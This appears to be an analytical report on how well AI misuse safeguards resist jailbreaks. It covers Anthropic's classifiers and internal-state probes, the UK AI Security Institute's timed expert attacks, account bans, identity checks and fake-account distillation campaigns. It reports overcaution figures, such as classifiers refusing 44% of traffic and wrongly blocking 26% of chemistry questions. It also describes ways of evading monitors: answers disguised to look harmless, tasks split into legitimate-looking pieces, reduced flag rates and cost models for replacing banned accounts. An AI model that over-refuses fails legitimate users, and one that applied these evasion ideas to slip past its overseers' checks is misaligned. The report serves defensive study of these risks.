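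An answer passed if another language model judged that it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 submitted reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When an answer had to match the full detail of the unguarded model's answer, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant passed on six across all their reports.

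The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to use. The half-detail scores, however, probably overstate the attacks' success, because many of the high-scoring answers were long and technical but left out the steps someone would need to do harm.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues discounted it because it relied on a software fault that showed users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The fault lay outside the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used it.

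Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial answers would help someone carry out a long project. If each of N steps succeeds with probability q, the project succeeds with probability qᴺ. They assumed that q is 0.95 with a fully detailed answer and 0.5 with a partial one, and that an attacker would get full detail on 60% of the steps and partial answers on the rest. Under these assumptions, the classifiers would reduce the chance of completing a 50-step project about 100,000-fold. This figure depends heavily on treating the steps as independent. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers could notice a mistake and ask again.

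In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. Participants faced eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the method, reports that 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. The number of participants may be higher, because the page also gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first level.

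Participants could read the published paper and see from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Two days into the challenge, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for passing all eight levels and $20,000 for doing so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's method to be borderline universal.

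Anthropic notes that the grader in its public challenge gave participants better feedback than a real attacker would have, since a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and then fix the weakness those users had found. The challenge therefore tested the classifiers without many of Anthropic's other controls. The main advantage Anthropic kept was that outsiders could not inspect the classifiers.

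### How much the classifiers added

The classifiers provided almost all the protection in the first test. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from the paid programme and ran them against different versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the ordinary Claude model. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it further to 0.5%. The rates were low even without safeguards because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters.

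The researchers then built a more practical version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to block help with chemical weapons. In a test on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Some prompts were designed to evade classifiers, but none could be revised after a failure, so the 4.4% is weak evidence of how well the system would resist a persistent attacker.

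This version used 23.7% more computation than Claude alone. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Specialists would have noticed the refusals more, because the classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science benchmark.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

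Further testing by Anthropic exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers could get a harmful answer that looked harmless unless it was read alongside the prompt. Disguising answers this way can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA's hardest questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability even less.

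Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then checks each new part of the answer together with everything before it. The new system used 50% more compute than the older one because a larger model now processed the answers.

To reduce computation, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front. It checks every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each leads only to a second check. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presented this two-stage version as the production system.

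### A classifier that reads Claude's internal states

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers Claude already computes while reading a prompt and writing an answer. At each token, it calculates

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

where aₜ is a long list of internal values from every layer of the model, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A higher z means that the conversation looks more harmful.

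During training, the developers average this score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. They also face the problem that each training example has a single label for the whole conversation. A harmful conversation may begin innocently, and the probe shouldn't learn to treat that beginning as dangerous. The developers therefore give the error at each token a weight proportional to

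exp(z̄ₜ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. Tokens that the probe considers harmless then count for almost nothing, while a confident false alarm counts heavily.

The probe takes almost no compute to run. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's Gemma models, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

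When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the system sends the conversation to a separate exchange classifier. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attackers, the combination let fewer attacks through than two separate classifiers did. The researchers chose the best weights using the same exchanges, which could have made the combination look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

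In this design, the defender uses the model's internal states to catch attackers who cannot see those states, whereas attackers in image benchmarks can read them.

Anthropic argues in its January 2026 summary of the work that an attacker can manipulate Claude's final output more easily than its internal states. The saved exchanges are weak support for this, because the people who wrote them were not trying to fool a probe. Attacks on the complete system are a better test, but the attackers could not see the probe's score. Neither test shows how hard it would be for someone who could read the internal states to manipulate them.

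### Four versions compared

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack all four versions. Participants could send prompts through an API and earn a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. They had to find a single method that got Claude to answer eight questions about weapons. For the last two versions, Anthropic also gave them practice questions and the grading criteria.

Cunningham and colleagues do not mention banning users. They counted queries only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, so repeated refusals evidently did not end a user's access.

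The table counts an attack as high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight. The hours are the participants' own estimates, and the cost is relative to the original design.

| Version | High-risk attacks found | Queries | Attacks per 1,000 queries | Hours to find an attack | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
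|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 27 (average for four universal jailbreaks) | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 100 (one universal jailbreak) | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 33 (average for all five) | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 30 (one attack) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

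The clearest improvement is in cost. The final version costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence that each version was harder to attack than the one before is weaker. Participants found one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries to the final version. At the two-stage version's rate they would have found fewer than two, so the difference could easily be luck. Even at the original system's rate, they would have found only about four. The evidence that the newer designs helped is better, because participants found eight high-risk attacks in almost a million queries to the three newer versions, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the original.

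The rates may also reflect changes in the testing. For the last two versions, Anthropic stopped charging queries against a limited credit, which could have encouraged people to send more queries of lower quality. That would lower successful attacks per query even if the system were no stronger. But the practice questions and larger rewards should have made finding an attack easier or more worthwhile. The versions also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues believe this made little difference.

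The hours do not rise steadily from one version to the next. The exchange classifier's other high-risk attack took less than 30 hours, so its average was between 50 and 65 hours, longer than the averages for the two versions that followed. With so few successes, one slow or unusually skilled participant can change an average a lot.

Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study. Anthropic's newer implementation of the original design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

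Participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version or the final one. The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and Anthropic said in January 2026 that nobody testing it had yet found a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paid volunteers' failure to find one therefore doesn't rule out success by better-equipped attackers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which also tested versions of the system.

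### If attackers held the classifiers

An attacker who could run Claude on their own machines would switch the classifiers off, leaving only the model's own training as protection. In the first paid test, that training lowered the attack success rate by about two percentage points, while the classifiers lowered it by more than 13.

An image benchmark would instead let the attacker read the classifiers but not remove them. Cunningham and colleagues report no test of this kind, so their results don't show how much of the protection would survive. The closest comparisons are tests of weaker, published classifiers. With full access to Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's researchers got most harmful prompts past it, but they got far fewer harmful replies past it when they could change only the prompt. Anthropic's system also checks replies, and a universal jailbreak has to get many detailed replies past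 it, so some of its protection might survive.

Access would also let attackers practise without being watched. The paid participants sent 198,000 queries to find one high-risk attack on the final version. The automated search that Chen and colleagues ran on a much smaller model could make that many attempts in under an hour. Most of its attempts are far cruder than a person's, but it can use the model's internal scores to guide the next attempt instead of relying only on whether a prompt worked.

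A well-funded attacker could practise without the real classifiers. Sharma and colleagues published their training method and their rules on chemical weapons, though they withheld some details for security. The attacker could use the published material to train a substitute for the separate classifier, prepare attacks on it and try them on Claude. The linear probe would be harder to imitate, because it depends on internal values that only Anthropic can read. Secrecy may therefore protect the probe more than it protects the separate classifier, and a leak of Claude's parameters may weaken the probe more.

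McKenzie and colleagues, in *STACK* (2025), built a pipeline of safeguards from openly available models and found that attackers could often get past it.

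## The UK AI Security Institute's timed attacks

Anthropic's paid attackers all targeted Claude and estimated their own hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed its own experts attacking systems from several companies. In December 2025, it reported that they took 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to break those of a system released six months later. Some of the protections responsible for that increase work only while the developer controls the system.

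### What AISI times

AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets the system to answer a high share of the harmful requests it was trained to refuse. They measure the expert time needed to find one. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The time covers finding an attack and applying it, but not the work of anyone who published the attack earlier. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. The time is also a poor measure of how much harm could follow. For its main comparison, AISI counted how often the system complied, and it warns that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too advanced for a novice to use.

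Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. AISI gives only one time for each system, although attack times can vary a lot, as they did for Anthropic's exchange classifier.

A recorded time is also only an upper limit on how long an attack needs to take. Where one expert took seven hours, someone with a better idea might have succeeded in one hour.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

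AISI's main comparison covers two unnamed systems released in 2024 and 2025. On the first, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, and the system complied with 98% of the harmful requests. On the second, the expert had to develop a new and more complex attack, which succeeded on 89% of the requests. AISI estimates that the second attack took about 40 times as much effort as the first.

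An image benchmark would show a much smaller change, because robust accuracy doesn't depend on how long it took to find the attack. By that measure, the first system resisted 2% of the requests and the second 11%. These scores may be too high, since the experts needed only an attack that usually worked and had no clear reason to perfect it. The extra hours help a company that can use them to notice an attacker and respond, but nearly all the harmful requests still got through.

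The 40-fold figure also compares two different kinds of work, because someone else had already invented the attack on the first system. If inventing it had taken three hours, to use a hypothetical number, the total for the first system would be 190 minutes, and the seven hours for the second would be only 2.2 times as long. The 40-fold figure is still a fair measure for an attacker who starts with public knowledge, since that person could break the first system in 10 minutes.

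The second system could quickly lose much of its advantage once someone publishes the new attack, because other people can copy it in far less than seven hours. The advantage lasts only if the developer fixes the weakness before the attack spreads.

If the two systems came from different companies, part of the 40-fold gap could reflect how much each company spent on safeguards rather than a change over time. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as happening between "model generations", but AISI says only that the systems came out six months apart, not that the same company made them. AISI also found roughly tenfold differences between companies' recent models.

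### Differences by harm, company and access

Three other comparisons help explain what the extra time depends on. The times for the two companies come from Davies, and the rest come from AISI's report.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, two kinds of harm | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
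| Recent models from two companies | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| Open-weight models and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The ratios of 30 and 15 follow from the times. AISI's chart labels all three additional gaps as tenfold differences "across providers". That label fits only the comparison of companies, so the other two labels are probably mistakes.

The comparison within one model is the most informative because the developer and the model's general ability were the same for both kinds of request. The model was probably closed, in which case its parameters were also secret for both. Attackers still needed only 10 minutes for the non-biological requests, so secrecy alone evidently gave little protection. The roughly five additional hours needed for the biological requests came from safeguards aimed at biology.

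AISI notes that developers may build a monitor for only one category of harm. Biological misuse may also be easier to block because a strict filter on biology requests inconveniences fewer legitimate users. Protection can be uneven even within one category, and AISI found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

AISI doesn't report how much of the extra time came from training the model and how much from monitoring it, so the safeguards for biology could have increased either the model's own robustness or the protection from restricted access. The comparison does show that neither a more capable model nor hidden parameters automatically produced the gain.

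According to AISI, differences between companies also usually depend on how much effort each company puts into building and testing its defences, and on which systems it chooses to protect with the most advanced ones. FAR.AI's July 2026 cost estimates also showed a large gap between companies.

The 15-fold gap comes from comparing open-weight models with well-defended closed ones, whose developers had probably put more work into safeguards, so it doesn't measure what a developer loses by publishing a model's parameters. AISI also doesn't report whether the experts changed the open models' parameters or only wrote prompts. If they only wrote prompts, they were more restricted than attackers in an image benchmark, but changing the parameters would break that benchmark's rules.

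Attacks on poorly defended closed models also succeeded quickly. Attacks on open-weight models took 20 minutes, between the 10 minutes for non-biological requests and the 30 minutes for the less protected company's model. Publishing the parameters therefore weakens protection most when the developer would otherwise have used strong safeguards. A cleaner experiment, which AISI does not report, would time attacks on the same model both on the company's machines with every safeguard running and as a download.

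Some forms of access fall between these two cases. A company may let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) or offer a version without some of the usual safeguards. AISI warns that either option can create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

### Capability alone adds little

Davies recalls that when he began this work, some people expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to refuse harmful requests. AISI tested this idea with data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. AISI compared the average success rate of human attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, the science benchmark.

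GPQA scores were only weakly related to robustness, accounting for about 10% of its variation (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies sees a slight tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, but one far smaller than the 40-fold change in expert time.

That contrast is loose because the competition data measure how often attacks succeeded, not how long they took. The models also came from six companies with different safeguards, and those differences could hide some benefit from capability. A better test would compare models of different capability with identical safeguards. Still, the result gives little reason to expect models to become more robust just because they become more capable.

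A more capable model can be easier to attack. AISI gives the example of an attacker and the model communicating in a form that a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret.

### Which safeguards would survive publication

AISI credits the gains to refusal training, real-time monitoring and rapid repair. These depend to different degrees on the developer's control. One example of refusal training is OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

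The next table shows what would happen to each under two kinds of full access. The middle column applies the rules of an image benchmark, and the last column is based on AISI's account of open-weight models.

| Safeguard | Attacker can read the system but not change it | Developer publishes the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains in place | Users can remove it cheaply |
| Real-time monitoring | Remains in place, but the attacker can study it and practise against it | Users can switch it off |
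| Rapid repair | Earlier repairs remain, but new ones would count as a new system | New repairs cannot reach copies that users already have |

Training and monitoring could both still help under the image benchmark's rules, but how much is unknown because AISI has not published timed attacks by experts who could read a commercial system's parameters and classifiers.

OpenAI's 2026 tests of GPT-5.5 give some idea of how much protection comes from training and how much from monitoring. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that persistent experts could get the model itself to give forbidden biological help. A separate classifier identified the most serious of these jailbreaks, and the final system blocked all the high-severity ones that OpenAI had verified. If the experts had run the model on their own machines, they could have switched off the classifier and kept the answers.

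A developer that controls the system can also repair it very quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, combined two software vulnerabilities with an attack on the agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns the harmful skill. AISI's 2025 report described early evidence that this could work without damaging useful abilities. In October 2026, AISI found that data filtering was effective in open-weight protein models, but that the effect did not necessarily last when someone fine-tuned them. These are specialised biology models, so the result may not apply to chat assistants.

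AISI still thinks strong safeguards on leading closed models are worthwhile because they can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards on closed models may therefore delay the spread of cyber abilities by only a few months, although AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest advances.

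### What the testers could see and do

AISI's testers have often had much more help than an ordinary user. AISI says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) that Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

OpenAI describes this access in most detail. AISI began testing its biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers received

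- unreleased versions of the safeguards
- models with some of their guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

OpenAI also turned off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and it disabled the system that bans accounts. The company acknowledges that real attackers would not have these advantages.

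Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, helped them refine their attacks. The company's paid attackers did not have those scores. Government researchers also received internal security information and systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

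None of these accounts mentions testers receiving a commercial model's parameters or gradients. The testers had something closer to black-box access with scores, along with detailed knowledge of the defence. This combination may be powerful, because in the earlier experiments on language-model defences, practising against a complete defence helped attackers far more than gradients did.

This help should make the recorded times shorter than an outsider would need. A tester who can see why a monitor blocked one attempt has a better idea of what to try next. An outsider would also have to replace banned accounts. OpenAI says that by the end of the 2025 tests, finding a universal attack that evaded all its monitoring took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. It expects a real user who triggered that many would eventually lose access.

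The collaboration may also have lengthened some of the attack times. AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI strengthened its monitors using the universal jailbreaks AISI had found. Across its biological tests with both companies, AISI uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Once a company has fixed the weaknesses its testers know, they need longer to find new ones, but an attacker with different ideas may not face the same delay.

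Many independent attackers might find a jailbreak sooner than AISI's small expert team did, even if most of them are less skilled. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the participants together did better than the best individual.

It's unclear how these effects change the 40-fold comparison, because AISI doesn't describe the access its experts had in each timed test. AISI says only that it tests through an API, a programming interface to the company's system, and that the safeguards sometimes differ from those in the public version. If the experts had more help with the second system, the effort an outsider would need increased more than 40-fold. If the companies had disabled bans in both tests, bans explain none of the measured increase, and a real attacker would also have to deal with bans, which would take time that AISI didn't measure.

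### Results from 2026

AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in 2026, which suggests that strong protection has spread beyond biology. In its 2025 comparison within one model, AISI needed only 10 minutes to break the safeguards on non-biological requests. The two results are not directly comparable, because AISI didn't name the 2025 model or say what kind of non-biological harm it had tested. But cyber misuse is difficult to guard against, since security professionals often need the same help as attackers.

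OpenAI reports that AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 produced forbidden answers to all the malicious cyber requests the company had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate tests by outside experts. Blocking attacks the company already knows about is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting a new search for attacks, and AISI could not check the final version.

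Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such an attack requires computing time and queries as well as a person's effort, so a system that would take an expert many hours to break by hand could take very little of that expert's time with the right software.

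AISI planned to publish regular editions of its trends report, but its blog listed no second edition by late October 2026. AISI may also get access to fewer systems before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) covers a restricted Claude model launched on 1 September for approved partners. eWeek points out that AISI could still find problems in a later review, but too late for its findings to change the safeguards before launch.

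## Query limits, monitoring and account bans

A company that hosts its own model can act against attackers as well as their prompts. It can limit an account's query rate, look for patterns in the account's history, close the account, ask for proof of identity, or reserve the riskiest functions for approved customers. Someone running a downloaded model faces none of these controls. Account bans can make a crude automated search for a working attack harder, but skilled attackers may need few queries, and some organisations have obtained thousands of fake accounts.

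### What a developer can do to an account

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most capable widely available model when it came out in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow down biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI is less concerned about a single harmful reply because it expects that someone making a weapon would need repeated, specific help with many steps. If so, a ban can still be useful after a successful jailbreak because it interrupts the rest of the project.

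OpenAI can also make the model stricter without closing the account. For accounts that OpenAI considers high risk, Astra refuses most cyber requests that could serve either attack or defence, and the monitoring systems examine more context. An attacker who raises suspicion while searching for a jailbreak then faces a stricter system.

Checking each prompt separately can miss a harmful project made up of harmless-looking steps. In April 2026, Anthropic found a company using Claude to run false profiles on more than 20 dating apps. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the profiles produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

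Developers also compare accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a group of accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Stateful detection for images compares only the queries, but a company can also use billing and connection records. If the automated jailbreak search that AISI announced in February 2026 needs many similar queries, reviewing them together could reveal it even when no single query looks suspicious.

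### The cost of replacing accounts

Suppose that an attack needs N queries, the service flags a share f of them, an account closes after k flags, and a replacement costs c. Each account then lasts for about k/f queries, so the attacker needs roughly

Nf/k accounts

and pays

cNf/k

for them, plus whatever the service charges for the queries. As an illustration, assume that the service flags half the queries and closes an account after ten flags, and that a new account costs $5.

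| Attack | Queries | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated text search (500 steps, 512 queries each) | 256,000 | 12,800 | $64,000 |
| Skilled person (assumed) | 300 | 15 | $75 |

Only the size of the automated search comes from research. It is based on the figures that Nasr and colleagues give for a widely used text attack, which needs internal scores that a hosted service can withhold.

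The cost depends on the number of flagged queries, not on whether a person or a program wrote them. Nasr and colleagues' automated search typically needed 110 queries to get past MELON on GPT-5 Mini, which would take six accounts and cost $30 on the same assumptions.

A person may need far more than 300 queries against the strongest safeguards. Anthropic's paid participants sent 198,000 queries to find one high-risk attack on its final classifiers. At the assumed rates, that many queries would use up 9,900 accounts costing $49,500, or 990 accounts costing $4,950 if the classifiers flagged only 5% of the queries. Both totals include the queries of participants who failed, so a talented attacker working alone might spend much less.

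A rate limit only delays an attacker. Assuming a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, one account would need 256 days to send the automated search's 256,000 queries, but 1,000 accounts could send them in about six hours. When half the queries count towards a ban, the rate limit hardly matters, because each account is closed after about 20 queries.

The developer could close accounts after fewer flags, but honest users would lose theirs too. If each block counted as a flag, and Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked a chemist's questions as often as they blocked those in GPQA (26%), the chemist would lose their account after about 38 questions.

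Attackers can also reduce how many of their queries are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues more than halved the flagged queries in one image attack by sending a larger number of harmless queries. A transfer attack is developed on another model, so the company sees almost none of the search, but the attack often fails against a defence that the attacker could not practise on.

After finding a jailbreak, the attacker can still be flagged for using it. If the project needs M more queries and the service flags a share g of them, the attacker needs (Nf + Mg)/k accounts in total. With 2,000 more queries and a 5% flag rate, the skilled person in the example would need 25 accounts instead of 15, for a total of $125.

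On these assumptions, bans would stop someone who cannot get a second account, and they would probably make a crude automated search too expensive for a hobbyist. They would barely slow a skilled person who needs a few hundred queries. A large company or a government could easily afford even $64,000, but would find it harder to open 12,800 accounts without the developer noticing that they were linked.

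### Published ban counts

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026). The number then rose almost eightfold, to 11.4 million, in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026).

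These totals are a poor measure of jailbreaking because they cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Part of the increase may come from broader counting, because the 2025 edition mentions only violations of the usage policy, while the July 2026 edition also lists violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals, up from 4% in the second half of 2024. The reversals were 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans, but many people who lose an account by mistake may never appeal.

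Counts for specific kinds of misuse are much smaller. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators both helped find them. OpenAI counts networks rather than accounts, and disrupted more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). One network can have many accounts, so the two figures are not comparable.

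Some investigations depend on outside help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating the group after a lead from WhatsApp.

### How long GTG-1002 kept its accounts

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

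Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, so some may have stayed open that long after the first detection. Anthropic does not say how many accounts the group had or when it started, so the time before detection is unknown. The operation must have lasted at least several days, because Claude kept track of the work across sessions spanning that time.

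The operators posed as employees of security firms and divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says this let them go unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, until their sustained activity led to their detection. Their tactics made f in the cost formula very small. A ban after ten flagged queries does little against someone whose queries rarely trigger a flag, so monitoring the whole account becomes more important.

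The volume of requests was also unusual. At its peak, the operation made thousands of them, several per second. A strict rate limit might have slowed the attack, but it would have inconvenienced customers who use the same agent for large programming jobs.

Other attackers have kept their access for weeks. In one case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, a criminal group stole a customer's API key, a code that lets software use Claude and charges that customer's account. The group used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. For such an attacker, c is close to zero and the account has an honest customer's history.

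### Thousands of false accounts

The operators of the largest known networks of false accounts wanted to copy Claude's abilities rather than jailbreak it. Their method was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic forbids other developers to use Claude for it without permission. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has warned of such campaigns since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of them in 2026.

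In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report described further campaigns. The table shows those for which Anthropic reported the number of accounts.

| Company accused | Period | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million |
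| Moonshot | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |
| Zhipu | Ten days | 273 | 770,609 |

These accusations and figures are Anthropic's own, and the company uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, while those in the worked example close after about 20 queries. They probably lasted longer because most requests for code or reasoning look like ordinary work. A jailbreaker asking about weapons could not expect to send that many. But the campaigns show that an organisation can get the 12,800 accounts required for the automated search in the example. Anthropic found one reseller managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

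One of the distillation campaigns included something close to a search for a jailbreak. An unnamed company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's normally hidden reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority of them, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If every request had counted as a flag, the company would have lost about 1,200 accounts and $6,000 under the assumed rules. Anthropic does not say how many accounts the company used or lost during this trial.

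Banning a large group of accounts may not end a campaign either. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so it can act against them all at once. If that works, attackers lose accounts they haven't used yet, and their costs rise above those in the formula.

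An account may also have many users. Anthropic investigated one that belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer's flagged queries could be missed among so many messages, and a ban would affect all the other customers.

### Bans and classifiers in a biology case

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request that the company's regional ban had failed to stop. The request was for help with a grant application involving research to make a virus more dangerous, and it came through a platform that gave scientists access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks that disguised the users' locations.

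The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered under new identities. Meanwhile, some of the platform's users had continued to reach Claude through business partners whose service did not store conversations. This limits monitoring, because investigators cannot go back and review those conversations.

The classifier had more effect than the bans, since it blocked all the exchanges linked to the original request. But the project continued, because the platform's developer then sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse. Claude also later gave editorial help with the research.

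Attackers can often switch to another model, so one developer's bans can protect its own model without preventing the harm. Zhipu's staff first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, gave up when its safeguards made the results worse, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

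### Identity checks and approved users

Identity checks can make each new account harder to obtain. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Anthropic said it did this in a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse. By September, it was also checking accounts that seemed to resell Claude or operate from unsupported countries, and it banned those that failed.

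If a check raised the price of a usable account from $5 to an assumed $200, the automated search in the example would cost $2.56 million and the skilled person's attack would cost $3,000. However, attackers who have not yet raised suspicion would still pay the lower price. Criminals can also use false identities or take over accounts whose real owners have passed the check.

A stronger measure is to withhold a dangerous function from most users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would initially get Astra's most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Everyone else can try to jailbreak the public version, but its safeguards are meant to block advanced cyber work.

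Restricted access helps most when the user's intent is unclear from the request. Anthropic gives the example of research on toxins, which could lead to medicines or weapons. It deliberately let much of this work through its classifier, because the classifier targets known biological weapons that a novice might try to make. Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

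Anthropic had detected no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use, while seven Chinese companies had targeted its public models. This is some evidence that restricting access works, although Anthropic may have missed some attempts. Restricting access also makes approved accounts more valuable to steal, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats to Astra.

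### Repair after discovery

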